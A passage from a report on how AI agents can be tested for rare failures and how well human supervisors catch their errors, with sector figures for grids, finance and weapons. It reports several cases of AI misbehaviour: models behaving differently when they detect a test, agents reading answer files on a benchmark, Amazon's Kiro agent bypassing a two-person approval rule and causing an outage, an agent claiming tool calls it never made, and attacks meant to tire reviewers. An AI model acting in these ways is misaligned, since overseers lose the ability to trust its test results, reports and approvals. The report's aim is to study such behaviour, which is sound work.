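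Counting a more common event than fatal crashes is one way to reduce the test miles needed. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Bishop (2016) suggested counting crashes, because seat belts and air bags will still prevent most of them from becoming fatal. A hundred cars could then drive enough miles in a year. Thomas (2016) replied that this works only if the cars encounter the same conditions as human drivers, and equally often.

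A grid operator could similarly count an agent's wrong switching commands instead of blackouts. But this is a reliable way to compare agents with people only if their minor errors lead to serious harm equally often. If an agent made half as many wrong commands as human operators, but each was three times as likely to cause a blackout, the agent would look safer by this count while causing 50% more blackouts.

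### Evidence that can replace some of the trials

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers would need evidence besides test driving. Engineers and statisticians have several methods, but each relies on an assumption that they cannot check with the test itself.

The first is to include prior knowledge in a Bayesian calculation. In a simple version of Littlewood and Strigini's formula, earlier evidence counts as b extra failure-free hours, so a system that has run for t₀ hours without failing has an even chance of running for another b + t₀ hours. If engineers believe that their experience with similar systems is equivalent to a million failure-free hours, a 1,000-hour test without failures raises the figure from 1,000,000 to 1,001,000 hours. Nearly all the confidence comes from that belief, so the method's reliability depends on how closely the new system resembles the old ones.

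Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two programs are. An observer with no prior view would still give a development method that had succeeded in all of its first ten projects a one in 12 chance of failing in the next. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) defends the use of prior knowledge because supposedly neutral priors can lead to conflicting conclusions about an event that nobody has seen, and a deliberately cautious bound can mislead people who use it in later decisions. These are good reasons to state prior beliefs openly, but they don't provide any prior knowledge about a new kind of agent.

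Simulation can concentrate on the situations in which failures are likely. Suppose a grid disturbance happens once in 10,000 hours. If an agent handles 3,000 simulated disturbances without a failure, its failure rate is below one in 1,000 disturbances, or one in 10 million hours. Waiting for 3,000 real disturbances would take about 3,400 years. In 2023, researchers at the University of Michigan trained simulated traffic to challenge a self-driving car and reported that this made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. This approach assumes that the simulator is accurate in rare conditions, where engineers have the least data to check it, and that the testers have not left out a dangerous situation.

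Engineers can also avoid testing the whole agent by proving that a small safeguard works. A program that blocks any command that would overload a power line is simple enough for a mathematical proof to cover every possible input, including those no tester would think of. Johnson and Butler warned in *Design for Validation* that such proofs are manageable only if engineers design the system with them in mind. For a safeguard, this means keeping it small and separate from the agent.

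In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini thought no practical problem was yet simple and well understood enough for a proof to give nearly complete assurance. Proof-checking software has improved greatly since then, and in 2009 an Australian team completed a proof for the core of an operating system, about 8,700 lines of code. But Littlewood and Strigini also objected that a proof applies to a formal description and not to the physical world, and that objection still holds. The safeguard will fail if its limit is wrong, if a sensor measures the current incorrectly or if the agent can send commands by another route.

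Finally, an operator can release the agent in stages and watch for failures, as companies have done with self-driving cars. By September 2025, Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver, which was enough to compare their injury rate with that of human drivers but not enough to settle how their death rates compare. Staged release depends on someone noticing each failure, early failures being tolerable and conditions staying similar as use grows.

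Early failures are a serious problem for this method. If an agent processes 1,000 payments a day for 30 days without a serious error, its error rate is probably below one in 10,000. If the bank then raises the volume to 10,000 payments a day, the agent could still make one serious error every day. A bank that caps each payment can accept that risk, but a grid operator cannot accept a few blackouts to learn the failure rate.

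### Why AI agents are harder to test

All these calculations assume that the agent will face the same mix of situations in use as in the test and behave the same way. There are four common reasons why it may not.

**Test cases differ from real use.** The National Academies committee describes a drone controller that beat the Swiss drone-racing champion by half a second. After the organisers changed the track slightly, human champions beat it easily. Unfamiliar situations can greatly raise an agent's failure rate even if they are uncommon. If 2% of an agent's work takes place in storms and it fails in one storm case in 20, its overall failure rate is at least one in 1,000, even if it passes a million tests in good weather.

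Al-Refai and colleagues found a gap between benchmarks and operational needs in each of the four engineering fields they surveyed, including power systems. They also found no standard way to evaluate whether agents are trustworthy. They highlight a vehicle safety practice in which engineers define the conditions a system is designed for, detect when it has left them and switch to a safe fallback. The same practice would let an operator apply an agent's test results only where they are valid, provided the agent or a monitor can recognise unfamiliar conditions.

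**The model changes.** Littlewood and Strigini's warning about repairs applies to every update of a language model, because retraining can change its behaviour in situations unrelated to the reason for the update. If a developer replaces a model every three months, one copy can run for about 2,190 hours before its record is out of date. Even without a failure, that record would only show a failure rate below one in 730 hours. A thousand copies working on independent cases without a failure could show a rate below one in 730,000 hours.

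An operator can keep using an old version so that its test results still apply, but then goes without improvements, including security fixes. Repeating the old tests on the new version is a good way to find obvious damage, but it supports a claim of a low failure rate only if the operator runs as many tests as the original claim required. New instructions, tools or data sources can also change what an agent does, even if the model stays the same.

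**Adversaries look for the failures.** A random test estimates how often an agent fails on inputs that arrive by chance. An attacker who finds one input that causes a failure can use it every time, so a flaw that affects one input in a billion may cause a failure in every attack. In 2023, researchers trained a program to exploit KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, although it did not play Go well in general. Ordinary games had revealed little of this weakness.

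Testers can imitate attackers by searching for failures. This measures how much effort it takes to break the agent, which is useful to a bank or an army but cannot be converted into failures per hour.

**The model detects the test.** Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests for years because their software detected when they were being tested and reduced pollution only then. Repeating the tests would never have exposed this. A language model may also respond differently in a test, even if nobody programmed it to.

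In 2025, Needham and colleagues had models rate how test-like records from tests and real use were. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated a test as more test-like than a real case 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. The same year, OpenAI and Apollo Research trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, and the rate of these actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model often mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and the researchers showed that this reasoning made covert actions less common. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

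If a model treats the trials as a test, 3,000 of them without a failure show only how it behaves when it thinks it is being tested, and the rule of three does not correct for this. Using records of real work as test cases makes a test harder to recognise. Monitoring the agent after release avoids the problem but exposes people to its errors.

### What each sector can test

Grid operators, banks and armed forces can all run cheap trials on a computer, but they differ in how many realistic trials they can add:

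| | Power grids | Financial systems | Weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap trials | Simulated faults and replayed disturbances | Replayed market data | Simulated battles |
| Main weakness | Recorded voltages do not respond to the agent | Recorded prices do not respond to the agent's orders | The enemy may use new tactics |
| More realistic trials | The agent gives advice while people operate the grid | Live trades with small limits | Exercises on a test range |

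Grid simulators can run many faults, and the physics of electricity is well understood, but testing an agent on severe disturbances is harder. These usually occur less than once a year on the western North American grid, so ten years of recordings would contain fewer than ten. Even if an agent handled all of them correctly, testers could not rule out a failure rate of one in four. They can create more cases by varying the recorded events in a simulator. But in the Iberian blackout, some plants disconnected before they should have, and a simulator that modeled every plant as following the rules would miss this.

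Finance has the best conditions for direct testing. A firm can let an agent trade real money under limits so small that errors cost little. At 100,000 orders a day, 30 trading days without a faulty order would demonstrate a rate below one in a million if the orders were independent, but they are not fully independent because orders on the same day share the same market. A calm month is also weak evidence of how the agent would behave in a crash, and trades too small to move prices cannot show what would happen if the agent traded on a large scale.

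Weapons are the hardest to test. If a new weapon selects the right target in all of 60 realistic exercises, it could still choose the wrong one about once in 20 attacks. Each exercise may require aircraft, vehicles, staff and a force that plays the enemy. Testers cannot put real civilians at risk, and they must guess how an opponent will try to deceive the weapon. US policy requires realistic tests against an adversary that adapts, but in a war the real adversary can learn from every attack.

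### Cuts to the Pentagon's test office

The Pentagon has reduced the office that checks whether such tests are adequate. Congress created the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after scandals over weapons that had failed in combat or in tests. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered large cuts to its staff and budget. He argued that the office did redundant work and slowed weapons delivery, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*.

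*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by Congress's audit office, the GAO, lists 89 authorised civilian posts at the Pentagon's weapons testing office in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. The number of weapons programmes the testing office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year. Members of Congress quoted further findings from the audit in a letter to Hegseth, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026). Some remaining staff had to oversee weapons outside their expertise, and they lost access to a central collection of test data for about two months. The auditors concluded that the cuts had raised the risk of delivering weapons with undocumented shortcomings.

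The letter also complained that the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by the end of July 2026. Without them, outsiders have less evidence about how weapons perform in tests.

Congress has so far protected most of the office's funding. The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026) gives the office's budget as $348.7 million in fiscal year 2025 and $336.1 million in 2026. For 2027, the Pentagon requested $112.4 million, a cut of two-thirds, while the Senate committee's defence bill would add to the office's duties. The law for 2026 requires the Pentagon to request enough for the office to carry out its duties, and the members of Congress argued that the Pentagon was not doing so.

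By early December 2026, Congress had not settled the 2027 budget, and the government was running on temporary funding that would expire on 11 December, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026). Spending on autonomous weapons is likely to grow in the meantime. MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill* reports that the House committee's spending bill includes $1 billion for the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group. That is about nine times what the Pentagon requested for the test office.

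## How often current AI agents fail in tests

Most published tests of language-model agents cover office work, such as answering customers or finding information online. They do not measure error rates in a control room or on a battlefield, but they show how often current models fail at tasks that require them to take actions, and whether a model that succeeds at a task once will succeed again.

### The Princeton study

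Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton University, tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used two benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks:

- GAIA has 165 questions that require web searches, file handling and several steps of reasoning. People typically get more than 90% right.
- τ-bench puts the agent on an airline's customer service desk, where it talks to a simulated customer and can change bookings or issue refunds. It succeeds only if the airline's database ends up in the correct state. The researchers used 26 of the 50 tasks, because an earlier team had found errors in the other 24.

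In the study, each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers then tried five rewordings of each instruction, made tools and logins fail 20% of the time, and changed the format of the data. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was.

They divided reliability into four dimensions:

- Consistency: whether the agent gets the same result, takes similar steps and uses similar resources each time.
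- Robustness: how much of its accuracy the agent keeps when tools fail, formats change or someone rewords the request.
- Predictability: whether the agent's confidence is informative. A well-calibrated agent succeeds on 80% of the tasks on which it is 80% confident. An agent with good discrimination is more confident about its successes than about its failures.
- Safety: how often the agent breaks a rule, such as checking a customer's identity, and how serious the violations are.

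The overall reliability score is the average of the first three. The researchers left out safety because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% could still have a high average.

### Outcome consistency

Suppose two agents each attempt five tasks five times, and both succeed in 15 of the 25 attempts (60%). Agent A always solves the same three tasks and always fails the other two. Agent B solves every task three times out of five. A's operator can avoid assigning it the two tasks it fails, but B's operator can't predict which attempts will fail.

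If p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed, the variance of the results is p(1 − p). This is largest, at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time. The consistency score compares the variance with that maximum:

outcome consistency = 1 − p(1 − p) ÷ 0.25 = (2p − 1)²

Agent A scores 1 on every task. Agent B scores (2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 0.04. An agent's overall score is the average across tasks.

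An agent that fails every time also scores 1, so the measure means little without the accuracy beside it.

### What improved in two years

Accuracy rose much more than reliability. The study's online dashboard is the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* from HAL, the Princeton group's project for testing agents. It shows the 15 agents' average accuracy on the two benchmarks ranging from 17% to 80%, but their reliability scores ranging only from 0.69 to 0.87. A reliability score is not a success rate, so 0.87 does not mean that an agent fails 13% of the time.

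Princeton HAL's dashboard pages *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* show the change on the airline tasks.

| | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
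| Calibration | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination (0.5 is guesswork) | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Attempts that broke a rule | 64% | 5% | 6% |
| Tasks with mixed results, out of 26 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Tasks solved every time, out of 26 | 1 to 3 | 12 or 13 | 18 or 19 |

The last two rows are calculated from the published scores, which are consistent with three attempts per task (78 in total) rather than the five specified in the protocol.

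The consistency score hardly rose, but it understates the progress. Claude 3 Haiku was consistent mainly because it kept failing the same tasks. GPT-5.5 solved 18 or 19 of the 26 tasks every time, which would matter more to an operator than the consistency score. Still, it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed on five others, so one successful trial is weak evidence that an agent can be trusted with a task.

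Calibration improved in most of the recent models. Discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models got worse. Weak discrimination is a problem for any operator who wants an agent to hand over the cases it is likely to get wrong, because an agent can estimate its average success rate accurately and still be unable to identify those cases.

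Most models handled tool failures well, but some did worse when the researchers reworded a request. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can attempt a task in more ways. Agents also tended to take the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit.

The newest models broke far fewer rules than the oldest. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation, which is discouraging for anyone planning to let an agent handle payments. GPT-5.5 broke a rule in five of its 78 attempts, or about one in 16, despite its safety score of 0.96. The average severity of those five was 0.6 on a scale where medium is 0.5 and high is 1, so at least one must have been high. These figures depend on a language model that judged the violations and may have made mistakes.

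### Models released since the study

In late November 2026, the newest models on the Princeton HAL dashboard were still GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. HAL reports that all the models added in 2026 were clearly more accurate than earlier ones, but that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors on the GAIA benchmark.

Developers have released many stronger models since then. OpenAI has compared its GPT-5.6 Sol with Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, none of which is on the dashboard. NC-Bench's *Vendors*, a list of benchmark results by developer, includes the even newer Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Carbon. In Epoch AI's *Models*, which ranks models by capability, seven of the top ten came out after the newest model in the Princeton study. The Princeton figures therefore describe models from spring 2026, and the best current models probably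 fail less often.

### Tests on grid, financial and military tasks

Tests closer to the three sectors differ in what they count as an error:

| Task | Sample | System | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running grid simulations | 69 tasks with two programs | Purpose-built team of agents | 7% and 3% of tasks |
| Researching company finances | 537 questions | OpenAI's o3 | 53% of questions |
| Changing bookings and refunds | 26 tasks, three attempts each | GPT-5.5 | 21% of attempts |
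| Recognising a tank | Not published | Maven | About 40% |

The grid figures come from *Enhancing LLMs for Power System Simulations* by Jia, Cui and Hug (2025). Their agents could look up the simulation software's documentation and correct their work after an error message. General models without this help, including GPT-4o, succeeded on fewer than 30% of the complex tasks. The test covered analysts' simulation work, where an agent can usually try again after a mistake, so the results do not show how often it would open the wrong switch when operating a grid. This is an example of the gap between benchmarks and operational needs that Al-Refai and colleagues found in power systems.

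The *Finance Agent Benchmark* (Bigeard and colleagues, 2025), written with industry experts, tests how well agents find and analyse information in company filings. Of the models tested at the time, o3 did best. The airline tasks are the closest match to payments in the table. Rabanser and colleagues also cite an example from real use, in which OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase in 2025 without getting the user's confirmation as it was supposed to.

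Trading is harder to score because a sensible trade can lose money. In late 2025 the company Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives. Four lost money over about two weeks, and GPT-5 lost more than 60%. Each model had only one account and the test was short, so luck may explain much of the ranking.

The figure for Maven, a US military system that finds possible targets in images, comes from a 2024 Bloomberg report. Soldiers recognised tanks 84% of the time, while Maven recognised them about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. The system has probably improved since. The figures mostly reflect missed targets, so they do not measure how often Maven would mistake a civilian vehicle for a tank, the error that matters most for unintended engagements.

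Tests of military decision support often have no agreed correct answers. Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three language models play leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. He reported in 2026 that at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games. This behaviour is alarming, but the 95% is not an error rate, because nobody can say which decisions in an invented crisis were wrong.

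### Defects in 42% of turns

*Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) reports a much higher figure for finance. Agents in finance and healthcare produced defects in 4,179 of 10,000 turns (41.79%), where a turn is one step in a conversation with the agent. The defects were split almost evenly between unsafe behaviour, misuse of tools and false statements. In 99 cases, the agent claimed to have used a tool when it had not.

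The turns came from a testing program rather than from banks or hospitals. The program was filled with traps, which are situations designed to make an agent fail. Bousetouane calls the result a "trap conditional" rate and warns against reading it as the failure rate to expect in use.

The average also depends on which agents went into it. Bousetouane used three of Meta's Llama models, none newer than April 2025, and ran each in two settings. In one, the agent had weak instructions, few guardrails and loosely described tools. In the other, all of these were stronger. Each combination supplied about a sixth of the turns:

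| Model | Weak setting | Strong setting |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 98.44% | 52.13% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 49.79% | 0.54% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 48.98% | 0.84% |

Half of the turns came from agents that Bousetouane had deliberately set up badly. The two larger models in the strong setting had defects in 23 of 3,333 turns, or 0.7%. A different mix of agents could have produced almost any average defect rate between 0.5% and 98%.

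In the strong setting, which had better instructions and controls, the two larger models made about 60 to 90 times fewer errors, while the smallest model's errors fell only by about half. But this setting changed many things at once, so the experiment cannot show which changes helped. Language models scored the turns. Bousetouane also works for the company behind the testing program, which promotes the idea that such controls matter.

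The sessions averaged ten turns, so if errors were independent, an agent with defects in only 0.84% of turns would have at least one in about 8% of sessions. This rate applies under deliberate provocation, which a bank's agent would face from fraudsters but not from most customers.

### Catalogues of incidents

Incident reports describe failures outside the artificial conditions of a test. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, collected 695 incidents from two public databases and sorted them into 12 kinds of failure. All 12 occurred both when people took part in each step and when the agent worked largely alone. When agents had more autonomy, the incidents included irreversible harm and harm to people who had never used the agent.

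In 2025, Amazon's Kiro agent was supposed to fix a bug. It inherited an engineer's access rights, bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes, and took a cloud service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours.

The catalogue's 695 incidents cannot be turned into an error rate, because nobody has counted the tasks that agents completed without incident. The rate would be about one in 14,000 if agents had carried out 10 million tasks, and one in 1.4 million if they had carried out a billion. The number of incidents is also uncertain, partly because many failures never reach the press. Wang and colleagues also checked 280 of the 2,775 records their search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the catalogue, which suggests they missed about 230 in all.

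### The distance from the tolerances in use

GPT-5.5 failed 20.5% of its attempts at the airline tasks. The table compares this with figures from power systems and safety engineering, as if the agent would fail equally often there:

| Standard | Failures allowed | How many times too high | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent record of relays on the western US grid | 4.3% of operations | 5 | 0.7 |
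| SIL 2 safety function, loosest limit | 1 in 100 demands | 20 | 1.3 |
| SIL 4 safety function, loosest limit | 1 in 10,000 demands | 2,000 | 3.3 |
| One outage in ten years, if one error in 10,000 causes an outage | 1 in 365,000 actions | 75,000 | 4.9 |
| One outage in ten years, if every error causes an outage | 1 in 3.65 billion actions | 750 million | 8.9 |

The last two rows use the earlier example of an agent that takes a million actions a day.

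The units do not match exactly, because a task contains several actions. If each airline task took ten steps and the errors were independent, GPT-5.5 would get about 2.3% of steps wrong, which would make the last two gaps about ten times smaller. The lowest rate in Bousetouane's study, 0.54% of turns, would still be about 2,000 times too high for the fourth row.

Aviation's limit of one failure per billion hours is further away. An agent that did 12 tasks an hour and broke a rule in 6.4% of them would do so about 0.8 times an hour, nearly nine orders of magnitude more often than that limit. If only one violation in 1,000 were catastrophic, the gap would shrink to about six orders of magnitude.

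Agents are much closer to matching people. Gemini 3.5 Flash failed 21% of its attempts at GAIA, according to Princeton HAL's *Provider* page for Google, while people fail less than 10%. The agent would need to more than halve its error rate to match people on these questions.

No similar ratio exists for finance or weapons, because financial rules mostly limit losses and no government has published a permitted rate of mistaken attacks.

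### Faulty benchmarks, missing safeguards and old models

Some recorded failures come from errors in the benchmark. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for the airline tasks describes answer keys that had the wrong passenger details or required the agent to cancel flights against the airline's policy. Removing the faulty tasks cut the apparent failure rate of GPT-5.2, on its highest reasoning setting, from 48.4% in Princeton HAL's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, original)* to 32.3% in *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Some of the 26 remaining tasks may also contain unnoticed errors.

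Other faults make agents look better than they are. The Princeton researchers found that agents working on GAIA could open a file containing the correct answers, and that some went straight to websites that had published them. The team blocked these routes before the final version of the study. In December 2025 it also withdrew a set of airline results because the agent's instructions included examples from the test, according to Princeton HAL's *TAU-bench Airline*.

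The samples are also small. With 26 airline tasks, GPT-5.5's true accuracy on similar work could plausibly be 14 percentage points higher or lower than the measured 79.5%. GPT-5.5 had five rule violations and GPT-5.2 had four, a difference too small to show that either model is safer. But sampling error of this size hardly affects a gap of several orders of magnitude.

A second objection is that most benchmarks leave out the spending limits, approvals or independent checks that any sensible operator would use. This is a fair objection, and Bousetouane's results suggest that the setting can matter more than the choice between two capable models. The measured rates are best read as how often the safeguards would have to stop an error. They do not show how often the safeguards would miss one, which would need separate tests.

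The newest models may also have narrowed the gap. GPT-5.5 failed about half as often as GPT-5.2, which came out a little over four months earlier. If failure rates kept halving at that pace, an agent would reach one failure in 100 in about a year and a half, and one in 365,000 in about six years. Two models are too few to establish a trend, so progress could be faster or slower.

This benchmark is too small to confirm such progress. Even if a new model solved all 26 tasks, its failure rate on similar tasks could be as high as about one in nine, by the rule of three.

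## Whether human supervision catches the errors

An agent that fails one task in five can still be useful if a person notices the failures before they do harm. Developers, regulators and armed forces rely on human supervision for this. How much it helps depends on the share of errors the supervisor catches, which researchers have only recently begun to measure for AI agents.

### The supervisor as a detector

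If an agent errs at rate p and its supervisor catches a share d of the errors, the rest get through:

remaining error rate = p(1 − d)

An agent that takes 10,000 actions a day and gets 1% of them wrong makes 100 errors a day. A supervisor who catches 90% of those errors misses 10, and one who catches 40% misses 60. A supervisor would have to catch 99 of the 100 to cut the rate of uncaught errors to one in 10,000 actions.

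Supervisors also make mistakes. If they block a share f of the agent's correct actions, they add (1 − p)f to the error rate, where p is the agent's own error rate. Suppose the agent errs once in 1,000 actions, and a supervisor catches half of the errors but blocks one correct action in 500. Over 10,000 actions, this supervisor prevents five errors and blocks about 20 correct actions.

Reviewing 10,000 actions a day at one minute each takes about 167 hours, which would occupy 21 people for eight hours without a break. If the agent errs once in 10,000 actions, each reviewer will come across an error about once every three weeks.

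A software filter can reduce the work by selecting the riskiest actions for review. If it sends the supervisor 2% of all actions, review takes a little over three hours a day. But the supervisor cannot catch an error that the filter misses. If the filter selects 90% of the errors and the supervisor catches 80% of those, together they catch only 72% of all errors.

### Why people miss errors

People miss more errors when errors are rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to screening baggage. When half of the images contained a tool, volunteers missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% did, they missed 30%. In later experiments, some of these misses turned out to be hasty responses that people corrected if they had the chance, but the effect persisted with harder images such as baggage X-rays.

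If people who supervise AI behave similarly, they will miss a larger share of the agent's errors as the agent becomes more accurate. When tools became 50 times rarer in Wolfe's experiment, the share of all images with a missed tool fell only about 12-fold. A more accurate agent would still leave fewer uncaught errors, but they would fall by a smaller factor than the agent's own error rate.

Frequent false alarms have a similar effect. When errors are rare, most alarms are false, as with the fraud filter that blocked about ten legitimate payments for every fraud. A supervisor who has dismissed ten false alarms will probably dismiss the next one too. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users who face repeated requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026)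 cites work that anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers or show them harmless-looking summaries.

Reviewers may also disagree about which alarms are false. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), people rated the risk of 125 agent actions, and their agreement scored 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

When time is short, a supervisor can check whether a request looks normal but not whether the records behind it are correct. More time does not help if the supervisor sees only what the machine shows. Breaking Defense's *Why A ‘Human In The Loop’ Can’t Control AI*, based on the work of former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig, points out that people who get all their data from a machine are not an independent check on it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) warns that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a mistake in its details.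 For example, an operator might approve a sound plan to isolate a power line without seeing that the agent had entered the wrong switch number.

### Experiments with military advice

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied it in 9,000 adults from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was their own side's or the enemy's. They then received advice attributed to an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

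Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a little more and 16% for those with the most. This suggests that a little knowledge of AI makes people rely on it more. But some of the changes were correct, so these figures do not measure how often people accepted mistaken advice.

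Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 US Army cadets at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey, using only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture. Cadets switched to a wrong answer suggested by the AI in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the comparison group. In trials where the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% and 18.2%.

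Cadets also changed their answer more often when they believed the adviser had undergone extensive testing (8.5% of cases) than when they believed testing was still under way (4.6%). The comparison group barely distinguished between the two. Training may explain the cadets' better results, but the surveys took place three years apart, and identifying aircraft on a screen is much less stressful than doing so in combat.

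Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. That figure is probably too high. Judging by the number of trials, it seems to include cases in which people kept an answer that already agreed with the advice.

### Experiments with AI agents

Researchers can measure how often people catch an agent's errors by planting errors for them to find. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected a coding agent's commands. One request in each session was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Testers rejected 13.6% of these commands. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

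Anthropic sells the agent and used the results to justify making the classifier the default in place of human approval. The testers were also not risking their own code, which may have made them less careful. But ordinary users approve 97% of requests, so quick approval also happens outside the experiment.

People and the classifier tended to miss the same commands. Of the 116 commands the classifier missed, people rejected only six (5%), compared with 15% of those it blocked. Adding human review of every command would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to only 89.6%.

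People did better in a study by Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, in which 113 people who did not work in software supervised a simulated assistant. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Yan compared three forms of supervision:

- Participants who approved every action blocked 59.6% of the seven.
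- Participants who saw only ten actions selected by a model, including all seven, blocked 53.9%.
- Participants who set rules in advance blocked about 40%. Most of their rules told the assistant to ask first, and they then approved two-thirds of the unauthorised actions it asked about.

All three groups reported a high sense of control. The differences between groups are uncertain because some participants may have welcomed the extra actions and because Yan added people to the third group without random assignment.

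The participants who had to approve each action also blocked about 6% of the actions the task required. That is a small drawback if seven in 18 actions are wrong, but if only one in 100 were wrong, the same people would block about ten correct actions for every wrong one they stopped.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 programmers complete tasks with an agent whose code sometimes contained a fault that the supplied checks did not reveal. The programmers fixed 28 of the 71 faults, and were highly confident in 79% of the cases they got wrong. Most had done some extra checking, but more than half of the failures followed general checks that were unlikely to reveal the fault, such as rerunning the supplied example.

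| Errors to catch | How common they were | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous command among coding requests | One per session | 13.6% |
| Hidden fault in a program | One task in three | 39% |
| Action beyond the assigned task | Seven actions in 18 | 59.6% |

People caught a larger share of errors where errors were more common, as they did in Wolfe's experiment. The tasks differ too much to conclude that frequency was the cause, but real agents will usually make errors less often than the agents in the last two rows.

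### What distinguished successful supervision

Supervision helped in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), an experiment with websites designed to manipulate users. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and watched a recording of OpenAI's Operator agent doing eight others. They could pause the recording, or skip ahead if they disagreed with the agent. Participants avoided ten of the 16 manipulative designs more often when supervising than when working alone, and two less often. The share who avoided harmful default settings rose from 33% when working alone to 80% when supervising.

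The participants often stopped the agent as soon as it did something unexpected, even if they had not noticed the manipulation. This worked because stopping had no downside for them, but an operator who stops an agent halfway through restoring power may leave the grid in a worse state.

In Dissanayake's study, programmers who found a fault spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed one. Those who found faults usually tested a specific requirement. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the faults and beginners fixed 17%. After the researchers showed participants their results from the first round, the share of faults they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, though practice may explain part of the improvement.

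But alertness may fade quickly. Programmers fixed half of the hidden faults that came immediately after an obvious failure, but only one of 11 hidden faults when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people.

A clearer display may not be enough to help people catch an agent's errors. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues redesigned the record that an agent shows its user (*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 2026). In a test with 12 people, the new design helped them find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

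People may pay more attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its individual requests. Some of those rejections probably happened because the user changed their mind, not because the agent made an error. Close supervision is also uncommon. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 30.8% of the software practitioners surveyed said they reviewed an agent's changes step by step.

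### The 2003 blackout

Supervisors can miss a problem when they do not know that their monitoring equipment has failed. The official US–Canadian inquiry into the blackout of 14 August 2003 found that the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working at about 2:14 p.m. that day. The screens did not show the failure, so the operators took the absence of alarms to mean that the grid was normal.

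Technicians received an automatic message about the computers and restarted them at 3:08, but did not check with the operators that the alarms were working. Between 3:05 and 3:41, three major lines failed. Other grid organisations phoned about signs of trouble, but the operators did not realise how serious the situation was until it was too late. The cascade began shortly after 4:05.

The inquiry concluded that cutting off about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before then might have prevented the blackout. The operators therefore had time to act but not the information they needed. A separate signal that regularly confirmed the alarms were working would have exposed the fault.

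### The Patriot incidents

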